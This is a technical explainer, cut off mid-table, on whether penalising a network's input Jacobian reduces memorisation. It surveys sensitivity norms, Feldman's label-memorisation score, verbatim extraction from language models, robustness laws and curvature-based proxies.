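# Penalising input sensitivity to reduce memorisation in neural networks: Jacobian regularisation and its computational cost

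## Input sensitivity, the Jacobian and memorisation

Jacobian regularisation is a method of training neural networks that discourages a network's outputs from changing sharply when its input changes slightly. A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable weights. Training normally adjusts those weights to lower a task loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are on the training examples. Jacobian regularisation adds a second number, a penalty on sensitivity, and training lowers the sum:

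$$\text{total loss} = \text{task loss} + \lambda \times \text{sensitivity penalty}$$

The factor λ sets the strength of the penalty. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary training, and when λ is very large, the network that minimises the total loss gives nearly the same output for every input.

Researchers have mostly used the penalty to protect networks against corrupted or maliciously altered inputs, or to improve generalisation (accuracy on new data). Some also hope that making a network less sensitive to its inputs will make it rely less on memorised training examples. But low sensitivity, good generalisation and little memorisation are separate properties, and a network can gain one without the others.

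### Measuring sensitivity

Suppose a network takes an input $x$ of $n$ numbers and returns an output $f(x)$ of $m$ numbers. Its Jacobian $J(x)$ is the table of partial derivatives with $m$ rows and $n$ columns: the entry in row $i$, column $j$ is the rate at which output $i$ changes as input $j$ changes. For a small change $\varepsilon$ in the input,

$$f(x+\varepsilon) \approx f(x) + J(x)\,\varepsilon,$$

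so the size of the Jacobian determines how far a small disturbance moves the output. There are several ways to turn a matrix into one size, and a function with two inputs and two outputs is enough to tell them apart:

$$f(x_1,x_2) = \bigl(2\sin(x_1+x_2),\; x_1-x_2\bigr), \qquad J = \begin{pmatrix} 2\cos(x_1+x_2) & 2\cos(x_1+x_2)\\ 1 & -1\end{pmatrix}.$$

At the point (0, 0) the cosine is 1, and the rows of the Jacobian are (2, 2) and (1, −1).

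The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, here √(4+4+1+1) = √10 ≈ 3.16. It measures average sensitivity. Over all input changes of length one, the mean squared change in the output is the squared norm divided by the number of inputs, here 10/2 = 5.

The spectral norm is the matrix's largest singular value, the biggest output change that any input step of length one can produce. Here it is 2.83, the change produced by stepping equally along both inputs. Stepping up in one input and down in the other moves the output by only 1.41.

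Both norms are computed at a single point, whereas the Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of output change to input change between any two inputs, however far apart. It is 2.83 here because the cosine never exceeds 1. At (π/4, π/4) the cosine is zero, so the gradient of the first output is zero and both norms drop to 1.41, while the Lipschitz constant remains 2.83.

The input gradient is the derivative of a single number, usually the loss, with respect to the input. Suppose the correct output is (1, 2) and the loss is half the squared distance from it. At (0, 0) the errors are −1 and −2, and weighting the rows of the Jacobian by these errors gives an input gradient of (−4, 0). To first order, changing $x_2$ does not change the loss, although it changes both outputs, because their effects on the loss cancel. If the correct output were (0, 0), the input gradient would be zero, but the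 Jacobian would be the same.

| Quantity | At (0, 0) | At (π/4, π/4) |
|---|---|---|
| Rows of the Jacobian | (2, 2) and (1, −1) | (0, 0) and (1, −1) |
| Frobenius norm | 3.16 | 1.41 |
| Spectral norm | 2.83 | 1.41 |
| Input gradient, correct output (1, 2) | (−4, 0) | (−2, 2) |
| Lipschitz constant | 2.83 | 2.83 |

Jukić and Šnajder (2024) base their method in *From Robustness to Improved Generalization and Calibration in Pre-trained Language Models* on two inequalities that connect these sizes. The spectral norm at any point is at most the Lipschitz constant. The Frobenius norm is at least the spectral norm and at most √r times it, where r is the rank of the matrix. Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a neural network is NP-hard, which makes it impractical for large networks, so people penalise the Frobenius norm at particular points and hope that this also reduces the spectral norm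 and the Lipschitz constant.

A network could have a small Jacobian at every training example and a large one just beside it. Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori (2017) raise this objection to their own method in *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models*, but report that ordinary gradient-based training did not find such solutions in their experiments on real and synthetic tasks. This is evidence about training procedures and does not rule out such solutions mathematically.

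The version of the penalty that most later work starts from comes from Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*. For a batch $B$ of training examples they minimise

$$\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} \text{task loss}(x) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} \lVert J(x)\rVert_F^2 .$$

The penalty takes the squared norm of each example's Jacobian and then averages the results, which makes it a per-sample penalty. Averaging the Jacobians first would let steep slopes in opposite directions cancel.

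Hoffman and colleagues trained a small classifier with a Jacobian penalty on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. The penalty cut the Jacobian's Frobenius norm from 32.9 to 1.1, but test accuracy barely changed, from 98.9% to 99.0%. Weight decay, an older penalty on the squared weights, left the norm at 4.6 and reached 99.2%. The network trained with the Jacobian penalty was far more robust to noisy and adversarially altered digits. The result shows that sensitivity can fall thirtyfold with no real gain in accuracy on clean test data. It does not settle whether the penalty helps generalisation elsewhere, because MNIST leaves little room for higher accuracy.

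### What one pass through a network returns

A forward pass runs an input through the layers to compute the outputs and then the loss. A backward pass works back through the layers, using the chain rule to compute the derivative of one number, usually the loss, with respect to whatever the programmer requests. Training uses the derivative with respect to the weights, called the weight gradient. The same pass can also compute the derivative with respect to the input, called the input gradient.

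A backward pass starts from a single number, but a network has many outputs. Multiplying the outputs by fixed weights and adding them up gives a single number to start from. The backward pass then computes a vector-Jacobian product, which is a weighted sum of the Jacobian's rows and has as many entries as the input. At (0, 0) in the example above, weights (1, 0) give the first row, (2, 2), and weights (1, 1) give the sum of the two rows, (3, 1). The input gradient is also a vector-Jacobian product, whose weights are the derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs.

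A Jacobian-vector product instead runs forward, from input to output. The programmer picks one input direction, and the forward pass computes each intermediate value along with its rate of change in that direction. The result is the Jacobian multiplied by the chosen direction, a vector with as many entries as the output. The direction (1, 0) gives the Jacobian's first column, which here is (2, 1).

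Computing the full Jacobian takes one vector-Jacobian product per output or one Jacobian-vector product per input, so a classifier for the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, needs 1,000 backward passes. Training must then differentiate through those passes to find how the weights affect the penalty, a procedure called double backpropagation.

### Embedded inputs, and a short history

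Pixel values vary continuously, so an image model's output can be differentiated with respect to them. A language model's input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. No token lies a hundredth of the way from "cat" to "dog", so the output has no derivative with respect to the token itself. But the model first replaces each token with its embedding, a vector of learned numbers that can vary continuously. Jukić and Šnajder therefore differentiate with respect to the embeddings.

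For text models, the Jacobian describes the response to small displacements of the embedding vectors, and nearly all of the displaced vectors correspond to no token. Replacing one word with another can move the input a long way, so a small Jacobian at the original vector does not bound the resulting change in output. Jukić and Šnajder tested their models on corrupted tokens as well as perturbed embeddings.

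Drucker and Le Cun (1991) penalised input sensitivity in *Improving generalization performance in character recognition*, which introduced double backpropagation to make a character recogniser do better on new data. A journal version, *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*, followed in 1992. They had to work out the derivatives by hand, and slow hardware limited them to networks with two hidden layers. Rifai, Vincent and colleagues (2011), in *Contractive Auto-Encoders*, applied a Frobenius penalty to the Jacobian of an encoder, a network that compresses its input into a set of features, so that the features would ignore irrelevant variation. Around 2017 several groups rediscovered the penalty, mostly as a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to cause an error. One of these groups, Varga and colleagues, found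 most of the earlier work only after their own version worked. Hoffman and colleagues reduced the penalty's computation enough for use on large classifiers in 2019, and Jukić and Šnajder applied it to pre-trained language models in 2024. This work aimed at generalisation, useful features, robustness and well-calibrated confidence rather than at reducing memorisation, which takes more than one form.

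### Label memorisation

In classification, memorising means fitting a training example's label only because that example was in the training set. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, turned this into a score. For a training set $S$ and an example $i$ with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$,

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr\bigl(h_{S}(x_i)=y_i\bigr) - \Pr\bigl(h_{S \setminus i}(x_i)=y_i\bigr),$$

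where $h_S$ is a network trained on all of $S$ and $h_{S\setminus i}$ is a network trained on $S$ with example $i$ left out. The probabilities run over the randomness of training, such as the random starting weights.

Suppose a photograph of a penguin chick is labelled "bird", and 96 of 100 networks trained with it classify it correctly, compared with 21 of 100 trained without it. Its score is 0.96 − 0.21 = 0.75. Feldman gives 0.5 as an example of a threshold, and by that standard the networks have memorised the label. For a photograph of a robin on a branch, the two figures might be 100 and 98. The score is then only 0.02, because nearly all the networks would have classified the robin correctly without training on it. If a photograph of a cat is mislabelled "bird", and 95 networks trained with it output that label but only one trained without it does, the score is 0.94.

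The penguin and the cat both score high, but only one is a mistake. Feldman argues that real data contain many rare subtypes, some of which appear only once in the training set. From a single example, no learning algorithm can tell a rare but genuine subtype from a useless outlier. An algorithm that does not memorise such examples will lose accuracy on the genuine subtypes, so when rare subtypes make up enough of the data, near-optimal generalisation requires memorising labels.

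Computing the score exactly would mean retraining for every example, which would take millions of runs for a set of 50,000. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, approximated it by training 2,000 networks on ImageNet and 4,000 on each of two smaller image collections, with each network trained on a random 70% of the examples. For each example, they then compared the networks trained on it with those that were not. About 32% of ImageNet's training examples scored 0.3 or more. Removing all of these lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing a random set of the same size lowered it by 2.6, so the memorised examples contributed more to accuracy than average. A penalty that stops a network from memorising labels may well lower its accuracy.

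Most projects still cannot carry out thousands of training runs, so a common substitute is input loss curvature, the speed at which the input gradient changes around an example. *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links* (Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues, 2024) connects this curvature to Feldman's score. The curvature is usually summarised by the trace of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input, which can be estimated from one trained network.

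### Verbatim and counterfactual memorisation

In language models, which have no single label to memorise, the main privacy and copyright concern is verbatim memorisation, which means reproducing a training sequence word for word. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual test. The model is prompted with the first k tokens of a training passage and picks its most probable token at every step. The passage is extractable with k tokens of context if the output matches the rest of it exactly. In the paper's example, a training text contains "My phone number is 555-6789", and the test succeeds if the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789".

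Whether training text can be extracted from a model depends heavily on the prompt. In a sample weighted towards repeated text, Carlini and colleagues could extract 33% of sequences from a 6-billion-parameter model with 50 tokens of context and 65% with 450. A failed extraction is therefore weak evidence that the model has not stored the text. The extraction rate also rose with model size and with the number of copies in the training data.

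A successful extraction can also mislead, since some text is easy to guess. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, compare each result with matched text that the model never saw. On Wikipedia, the model OLMo 2 32B completed about 7.5% of 10-token endings from its training data, but also about 1.8% of comparable endings from outside it, so roughly 24% of the apparent extractions were false positives. Longer targets reduce this problem, and 50 tokens is a common choice, but a single different token makes an exact match fail. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, could not reproduce 10 to 20% of the sequences they sampled from an existing catalogue of memorised text, probably because small numerical differences between machines changed a few tokens.

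Counterfactual memorisation applies Feldman's leave-one-out idea to text. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it as a model's expected performance on a document when it was trained on that document, minus its expected performance when it was not. They measure performance as the share of next tokens the model predicts correctly given the true preceding text. They trained 400 small models per dataset, each on a random quarter of the documents. A news dispatch in capital letters scored 0.65, while a templated stock-market notice with many near-copies in the data scored 0.04.

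The two measures can give opposite results for the same text. A model may reproduce verbatim a licence notice that appears on thousands of web pages, but removing one copy from the training data has almost no effect, so the notice's counterfactual score is near zero. Conversely, suppose that training on a rare document raises a model's next-token accuracy on it from 40% to 90%, a counterfactual score of 0.5. If the remaining errors were independent, the chance of getting 50 tokens in a row right would be 0.9^50, or about half a percent, and the document would almost always fail the verbatim test. A penalty could lower one measure without changing the other, so anyone claiming that it "reduces memorisation" has to say which measure they mean.

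### What the generalisation gap can and cannot reveal

The easiest sign of memorisation to measure is the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's performance on its training data and on new data. Feldman proves that the label memorisation score, averaged over the training set and in expectation over random training sets, equals the expected gap between training accuracy and the accuracy on new data of a network trained on one fewer example. If training accuracy is 100% and test accuracy is 80%, the mean score is about 0.20. If a penalty lowers training accuracy to 90% and leaves test accuracy at 80%, the mean score halves, but the network does no better on new data.

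The average score is of very little use to someone worried about one patient's record, because individual scores can differ widely from it. A mean of 0.10 could come from every example scoring 0.10, or from one example in ten scoring 1 and the rest scoring 0.

The gap between training and test loss is almost useless for detecting verbatim memorisation. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, had a training loss only about 10% below its test loss. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr et al., 2020) picked out 1,800 suspicious samples from text generated by GPT-2 and confirmed that more than 600 were verbatim training text, including names, phone numbers and addresses. Many people had taken small gaps like GPT-2's to mean that large language models did not memorise individual documents, but a few hundred passages in 40 gigabytes of text are far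 too few to noticeably change the average loss.

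## Why a less sensitive network might memorise less

Penalising sensitivity might reduce memorisation because a network that memorises a wrong label has to give that example a different output from similar, correctly labelled examples. The closer the examples are, the more steeply the output has to change. A network whose output cannot change that steeply cannot fit both the wrong label and the correct labels nearby.

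### The slope argument

Take two training points, $x_a$ and $x_b$, a distance $r$ apart, and suppose the network's outputs at them differ by $\Delta$. Along the straight line from one to the other, the small changes in output must add up to the whole difference:

$$f(x_b)-f(x_a)=\int_0^1 J\bigl(x_a+t(x_b-x_a)\bigr)\,(x_b-x_a)\,dt .$$

The average slope along the line is therefore at least $\Delta/r$. A small step changes the output by at most its length times the spectral norm at that point, so the spectral norm must be at least $\Delta/r$ somewhere on the line, and the Lipschitz constant must be at least as large.

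Suppose a network outputs the probability that a photograph shows a cat, and it outputs 0.9 for a correctly labelled cat. A second photograph of a cat, at a distance of 0.25 from the first, is mislabelled "dog", and the network fits that label by outputting 0.1. The outputs differ by 0.8, so the slope between the photographs must reach at least 0.8/0.25 = 3.2. If a penalty kept the slope below 1 everywhere, the output for the second photograph could not fall below 0.9 − 0.25 = 0.65, and the network would classify it as a cat despite the label. If the photographs were 2 apart, fitting the wrong label would require a slope of only 0.4, which the limit would allow.

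Even when the two photographs are close together, the network can also reduce the slope by becoming less confident. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 fit both labels with a slope of 0.8. This raises the task loss on the correctly labelled photograph, and probably on nearby photographs of other cats, so whether it lowers the total loss depends on λ and the number of correctly labelled neighbours.

The argument also relies on two assumptions that can fail: that the penalty limits the slope between training points, and that wrongly labelled examples have close neighbours.

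### Flat at the training points, steep between them

The usual penalty measures the Jacobian only at the training points. In the cat example, the output could follow an S-shaped curve that is level at both photographs and steepest halfway between them, where its slope would be 4.8. The Jacobian, and therefore the penalty, could then be zero at both photographs even though the network had memorised the wrong label.

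Ordinary training already produces something like this shape. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) trained a network to 100% training accuracy on MNIST and measured the Jacobian's Frobenius norm along an ellipse through three training digits. The norm dropped sharply near each digit and rose between them. Along random ellipses, which passed near no real digit, the norm stayed roughly constant. They measured the Jacobian of the class probabilities, which change little once a network is confident, and networks are usually most confident on their training examples.

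A network can fit a wrong label and still avoid the penalty if the mislabelled point is in the middle of a flat region of some width, with all the steepness at the region's edge. This is less contrived than being flat at the training points and steep just beside them, a pattern that Varga and colleagues did not find.

### How far apart the training points are

In high dimensions, points drawn at random tend to be far apart. On a sphere of radius 1, two random points are typically about 1.41 apart, whatever their labels. A network therefore needs no steeper a slope to fit a wrong label than a correct one.

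Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, give an explicit construction. As long as the number of points $n$ grows no faster than a power of the dimension $d$, all of them are almost certainly at least 1 apart. Centre a smooth bump on each training point, with a height equal to that point's label and falling to zero at a distance of 1, and add the bumps up:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} g\bigl(\lVert x-x_i\rVert\bigr)\,y_i,\qquad g(0)=1,\quad g(a)=0 \text{ for } a\ge 1 .$$

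This function fits every label exactly, even if the labels are random, and its Lipschitz constant does not grow with $n$ or $d$. It is a lookup table that needs $n(d+1)$ parameters to store each training input and its label. A smooth function can therefore memorise the whole training set.

With few dimensions or very many points, neighbours must be close together, so the slope argument applies again. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops most assumptions about how the inputs are distributed and finds that a smooth fit may be possible when $n$ is polynomial in $d$, but impossible when $n$ grows faster than exponentially in $d$. One of its lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant, as *Does Order Matter* (2026) summarises it, is of order $n^{1/d}$, because $n$ points packed evenly into a bounded space are about $n^{-1/d}$ apart. Ignoring constants, a million points require a slope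 of about 1,000 in two dimensions, 4 in ten dimensions and 1.15 in a hundred.

Real images lie between these extremes. They have thousands of pixels but vary in far fewer independent ways, and some are near-duplicates. If two identical images have different labels, $r$ is zero and no function can fit both. In language models, $r$ is a distance between embedded inputs. Replacing a single token can move the input a long way, so the slope argument is probably weaker there.

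### How many parameters a smooth fit requires

The lookup table fits noise smoothly, but only because it has so many parameters. Bubeck and Sellke's main theorem shows that this is unavoidable. Let $\sigma^2$ be the noise level, meaning the average variance of the label once the input is known. Even the best possible predictor has an expected squared error of $\sigma^2$, so a model whose training error is clearly lower must have fitted some of the noise. The theorem says that, with high probability over the draw of the training data, every function in a family with $p$ parameters satisfies

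$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\bigl(f(x_i)-y_i\bigr)^2\le\sigma^2-\epsilon\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

where $\gtrsim$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. Fitting $n$ labels at all takes roughly $n$ parameters. Fitting them smoothly takes about $nd$.

The proof assumes that the input distribution satisfies isoperimetry, meaning that any function with a small Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. The uniform distribution on a high-dimensional sphere has this property. A single function with Lipschitz constant $L$ therefore matches $n$ random labels with probability at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$, and the probability that some function in a family of $N$ does so is at most $N$ times larger. A family with $p$ parameters behaves like one with about $e^{p}$ distinct members, up to logarithmic factors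 in the exponent, so it is very unlikely to contain a good fit unless $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$, or equivalently, unless $L$ is at least about $\sqrt{nd/p}$.

Suppose a model exactly fits every label in a set of a million examples with 100 effective dimensions and $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, so that $\epsilon/\sigma = 0.5$. Ignoring the hidden factors, its Lipschitz constant must be at least 5 with a million parameters, 0.5 with a hundred million and 0.05 with ten billion. For a large enough model, this lower bound is too small to matter. A limit on slope could therefore stop a small network from memorising noise without stopping a large one.

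It is hard to say which real networks are large enough. For MNIST, Bubeck and Sellke guess an effective dimension between 15 and 150, and from this estimate that a network needs one to ten million parameters. Earlier experiments had found robust networks with 200,000 to 3 million. For ImageNet they estimate 10 to 100 billion, whereas the networks people had trained for robustness had 0.1 to 1 billion. They call the comparison "highly speculative", mainly because nobody knows the effective dimension of photographs. The theorem also concerns squared error, although *Does Order Matter* cites later work that extends it to common classification losses.

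The theorem applies only to a function's steepest slope. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can fit noisy data while its squared gradient, averaged over the input distribution, is exponentially small, because the steep parts fill so little of a high-dimensional space. Jacobian regularisation penalises an average, so it may not stop a network from fitting noise.

### Large networks that fit wrong labels smoothly

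Even if a smooth function that memorises exists, training might never find it. Gamba, Englesson and colleagues (2022) looked for one in *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation*. They gave wrong labels to 20% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained convolutional networks of widths 1 to 64 for 4,000 epochs (full passes through the data), with no explicit regularisation. The narrowest networks fitted mostly the correct labels. Networks of width 15 were just wide enough to fit all the labels, including the wrong ones.

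The norm of the loss's input gradient was measured for each network, both at the training images and along paths of slightly altered versions of them. The norm peaked at about width 15, and the peak was higher around mislabelled images, as expected from the slope argument. It fell in wider networks, although they still fitted every wrong label. The widest networks confidently gave the wrong label throughout a sizeable neighbourhood of each mislabelled image.

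A small loss gradient is weak evidence of smoothness, because it vanishes on any well-fitted example (the next section explains why). The constant wrong predictions along the paths are better evidence. *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* (2023) finds that an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant over the whole input space also peaked near the point where networks could just fit the data, then fell. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) reports the same rise and fall in both upper and lower bounds.

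Gamba and colleagues also trained networks on CIFAR-10 with every label wrong. Test accuracy was close to chance, but the loss around the training images again became smoother as the networks grew. So a network can become less sensitive while it memorises an entire training set and fails to generalise.

In *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026), the Lipschitz constant fell steadily as the share of random labels rose from 0 to 1. This would contradict the slope argument only if the networks had fitted the random labels. Uniformly random labels pull the output towards every class equally, so a network that averages over them instead of fitting each one becomes flatter.

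### Sensitivity in networks that memorise

Despite these objections, sensitivity and memorisation often rise together. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) compared networks trained on real data with networks trained on random inputs or random labels, which a network can fit only by memorising.

"A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks" also measures "loss-sensitivity", the derivative of the average loss later in training with respect to an earlier training example, calculated back through all the weight updates in between. In a small network trained on 1,000 shrunken MNIST digits, only some examples had a large effect on the loss, whereas nearly all did when the data were random. Loss-sensitivity describes how a training example shapes the resulting network, while the ordinary input gradient describes how a finished network responds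 to its input. A low value of one does not imply a low value of the other, so this result should not be mistaken for evidence about the Jacobian.

Their second measure is closer to the slope argument. They counted the validation images for which some nearly invisible change, at most 0.3 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, altered the predicted class. The share of such images was higher when more of the training data was noise. It also rose sharply during training once a network had learned the general patterns and began to fit random labels, by which point accuracy on validation images was already falling.

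Arpit and colleagues also tested six standard regularisers, none of which was a Jacobian penalty. They included weight decay, noise added to the inputs, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. With suitable settings, these lowered the final training accuracy on random labels with little loss of validation accuracy on real data. Dropout worked best, especially when combined with adversarial training. Regularisation can therefore reduce memorisation, but Feldman and Zhang object that the regularised networks still memorised a significant fraction of the random labels and fitted the real training data almost perfectly.

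Novak and colleagues worked on a larger scale, comparing 2,160 fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 alone. The networks differed in width, depth, optimiser and other settings, but all had reached 100% training accuracy. Those with a smaller Jacobian norm at the test images tended to have a smaller generalisation gap, and the same held on three other image datasets. When they trained pairs of networks with identical settings, one on true labels and one on random labels, the network trained on random labels had the larger norm. *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* (2020) extends the link between sensitivity and test loss to convolutional networks.

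This result also bears on memorisation, because Feldman's average memorisation score equals the expected generalisation gap. But it comes from comparing whole networks, and the pattern is much less consistent across individual images. Novak and colleagues found misclassified test images whose Jacobian norms were many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified ones. They also did not expect the pattern to hold for every task. In weather forecasting, for example, a small change in the input can change the correct answer, which rarely happens when classifying photographs.

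### Input loss curvature

Input loss curvature gives one number per example, so it can be compared with individual memorisation scores. Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, estimated it by moving each image a short way in random directions and measuring how much the input gradient changed. They averaged the results over all epochs of a single training run. (Curvature with respect to the weights is a different quantity, which a later section covers.)

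The cosine similarity between these results and the scores that Feldman and Zhang had obtained from thousands of networks was 0.82 on CIFAR-100 and 0.72 on ImageNet. Without weight decay, it was 0.73 and 0.66. These figures are less impressive than they sound, because cosine similarity, unlike correlation, can be high for two unrelated lists of non-negative numbers. For two long lists of independent random numbers between 0 and 1, it is about 0.75. The baseline is lower for skewed data like these, but still well above zero.

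Garg and colleagues' test with deliberately mislabelled images is more convincing. They gave 1% to 10% of the training images wrong labels, trained a network until it overfitted, and ranked the images by curvature. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen mislabelled image has higher curvature than a randomly chosen clean one, and guessing would give 50%.

| Training images | AUROC, 1% wrong labels | AUROC, 10% wrong labels |
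|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.4% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 90.9% | 84.3% |

High curvature also helped identify errors already in ImageNet. When the network was trained without weight decay, 45 of the 100 images with the highest curvature belonged to duplicate pairs with conflicting labels.

Examples that a network memorises tend to have high curvature. But a Jacobian penalty acts on slope, which can be large even where curvature is zero, as on a steep straight line. Averaging curvature over epochs also matters, because the average includes the period when the network is learning an example, and the finished network may be flat around that example.

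Ravikumar and colleagues tried to put the link on a theoretical footing. For an example $i$ in a training set $S$ of $m$ examples, with a loss between 0 and $L$, they prove that with high probability

$$|\mathrm{mem}(i)|\le\frac{1}{L}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Curv}(x_i;\,S\setminus i)\bigr]+c,$$

$$c=\frac{\rho\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\alpha\rVert^3}{6L}+\frac{m\beta+(4m-1)\gamma+2(m-1)b}{L}.$$

The curvature in this bound is that of a network trained without example $i$. The offset $c$ combines the constants from the bound's assumptions. Removing one example must change the expected loss by at most β, the training loss must be within γ of the loss on new data, and the expected loss must be within $b$ of the best possible. The data must contain near-duplicates separated by a small displacement α, and ρ limits how fast the curvature can change.

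The bound is weak because three terms in the offset are multiplied by the size of the training set. A memorisation score can never exceed 1, so an upper limit above 1 is uninformative. With 50,000 examples, the γ term alone exceeds 1 unless training loss and test loss agree to within about one part in 200,000 of $L$. In networks that memorise heavily, the gap between the two losses is far larger. Ravikumar and colleagues emphasise that the offset is the same for every example, so memorisation should rise roughly in line with curvature. Their experiments on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet found such a relationship, but an upper bound this loose cannot explain it.

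They also prove that differential privacy, a guarantee that no single example can change the outcome of training by much, limits average curvature. The theorem does not imply that a network with low curvature is private.

### Curvature and copied images

Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, applied the idea to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step and sometimes reproduce a training image. They trained models on between 128 and 4,096 ImageNet images, and on 128 or 10,240 face photographs from CelebA. At intervals they generated 10,000 images and counted those that were much closer to one training image than to any other.

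Average curvature over the training images rose with the share of copies, but it began rising before any copying started. On the faces, average curvature over images outside the training set diverged from that over the training images at about the step when copying accelerated, which made the divergence a better warning. On ImageNet, the loss on images outside the training set kept falling throughout, so it gave no warning.

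The method failed for single images. Once a model copied heavily, it reproduced every training image, some far more often than others, but an image's curvature did not predict how often the model copied it.

Sule and colleagues then used a counterfactual definition of memorisation to derive a bound that again depends on the curvature of a model trained without the image. To test it, they removed the ten most-copied images from two training sets and retrained. For most of training, curvature at the removed images roughly followed the difference in loss between the original and retrained models, but it stopped doing so late in training, when the models were heavily overfitted. They describe the bound as "a plausibility argument", and its offset grows with the size of the dataset.

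### Rare examples

If a penalty did prevent memorisation, it would also stop the network from learning rare subtypes, and Feldman estimates how much this would raise the error rate. His example has 50,000 subtypes whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the second most common is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. In a training set of 50,000 examples drawn from these subtypes, about 17% of the examples are the only one of their subtype. With ten equally common classes, the optimal error rate is about 15%, and a learner that fails to fit these single examples would have an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

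In ImageNet, Feldman and Zhang identified 1,641 pairs in which memorising one training image markedly raised accuracy on one test image. The pairs involved 1,462 test images, 1,298 of which depended on a single training image. In most pairs, the two images looked alike. Differentially private training, which prevents a network from memorising individual labels, also lowers accuracy. Feldman cites accuracies of 98% with private training and 99.2% without it on MNIST, and 82.7% and 92.8% on photographs of house numbers. Private training also adds noise to the weight updates, so the lack of memorisation may not account for all of the loss.

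It is unsettled how widely the argument applies. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, warns that memorisation can do harm when many labels are wrong, and that the theoretical settings may not resemble typical datasets. By contrast, *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

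If the slope argument is right, a penalty might avoid much of this loss of accuracy. Fitting a wrong label among many close, correctly labelled neighbours takes a steep function, and Feldman agrees that memorising such a label is unnecessary and can be harmful. A rare but genuine example may lie far from all the others, so fitting it takes little slope. Penalising slope could therefore stop the network memorising wrong labels while still letting it memorise rare examples. That would be close to ideal for accuracy but nearly the opposite of what privacy requires, because an unusual medical record is isolated in this way and would stay memorised.

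### What a correlation leaves open

In most of these studies, researchers changed the data, the size of the network or the length of training, and then measured sensitivity. Novak and colleagues' matched pairs come closest to showing a cause, because switching to random labels made the networks more sensitive. A penalty instead changes sensitivity itself, lowering it in the hope that memorisation will also fall.

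Reducing a network's sensitivity may not reduce memorisation. A penalised network could stop fitting its wrong labels, or it could keep fitting them and become flat around each mislabelled example, as Gamba and colleagues' wide networks did without any penalty. The measured Jacobian norm would fall in both cases. An experiment could tell them apart by holding the network and the data fixed, varying λ, and counting how many planted wrong labels the network still fits.

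## Choosing which derivative and which norm to penalise

Before varying the penalty weight λ, a researcher has to choose which output to differentiate, which norm to apply, which layers to cover and at which inputs to measure the derivative. These choices determine whether the penalty can act on a memorised example at all. They also determine how much computation it requires, which is calculated in the next section.

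### The loss, the logits, the probabilities or a hidden layer

A classifier computes its answer in stages. Its hidden layers turn the input $x$ into internal features $h(x)$, and its last layer turns those into one score per class, the logits $z(x)$. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities $p(x)$ that add up to 1, and the loss $\ell$ compares the probabilities with the label. A penalty can use the derivative of any of these with respect to the input:

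$$\lVert\nabla_x \ell\rVert^2,\qquad \lVert J_z(x)\rVert_F^2,\qquad \lVert J_p(x)\rVert_F^2,\qquad \lVert J_h(x)\rVert_F^2 .$$

Drucker and Le Cun penalised the gradient of the loss, while Rifai and colleagues penalised a hidden layer.

Logistic regression, a classifier with two classes and no hidden layers, shows how the options differ. It has a single logit, $z = w\cdot x + b$, and gives the label $y=1$ a probability of $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The loss is $-y\ln p-(1-y)\ln(1-p)$. By the chain rule,

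$$\nabla_x \ell=\frac{d\ell}{dp}\cdot\frac{dp}{dz}\cdot\nabla_x z=\frac{p-y}{p(1-p)}\cdot p(1-p)\cdot w=(p-y)\,w .$$

The gradient of the probability is $p(1-p)w$, and the gradient of the logit is just $w$.

Take a training example with label 1 at a distance of 1 from the decision boundary, so that its logit equals the length of $w$. As training fits the example more closely, $w$ gets longer:

| Length of w | Probability of the label | Loss gradient | Probability gradient | Logit gradient |
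|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.197 | 1 |
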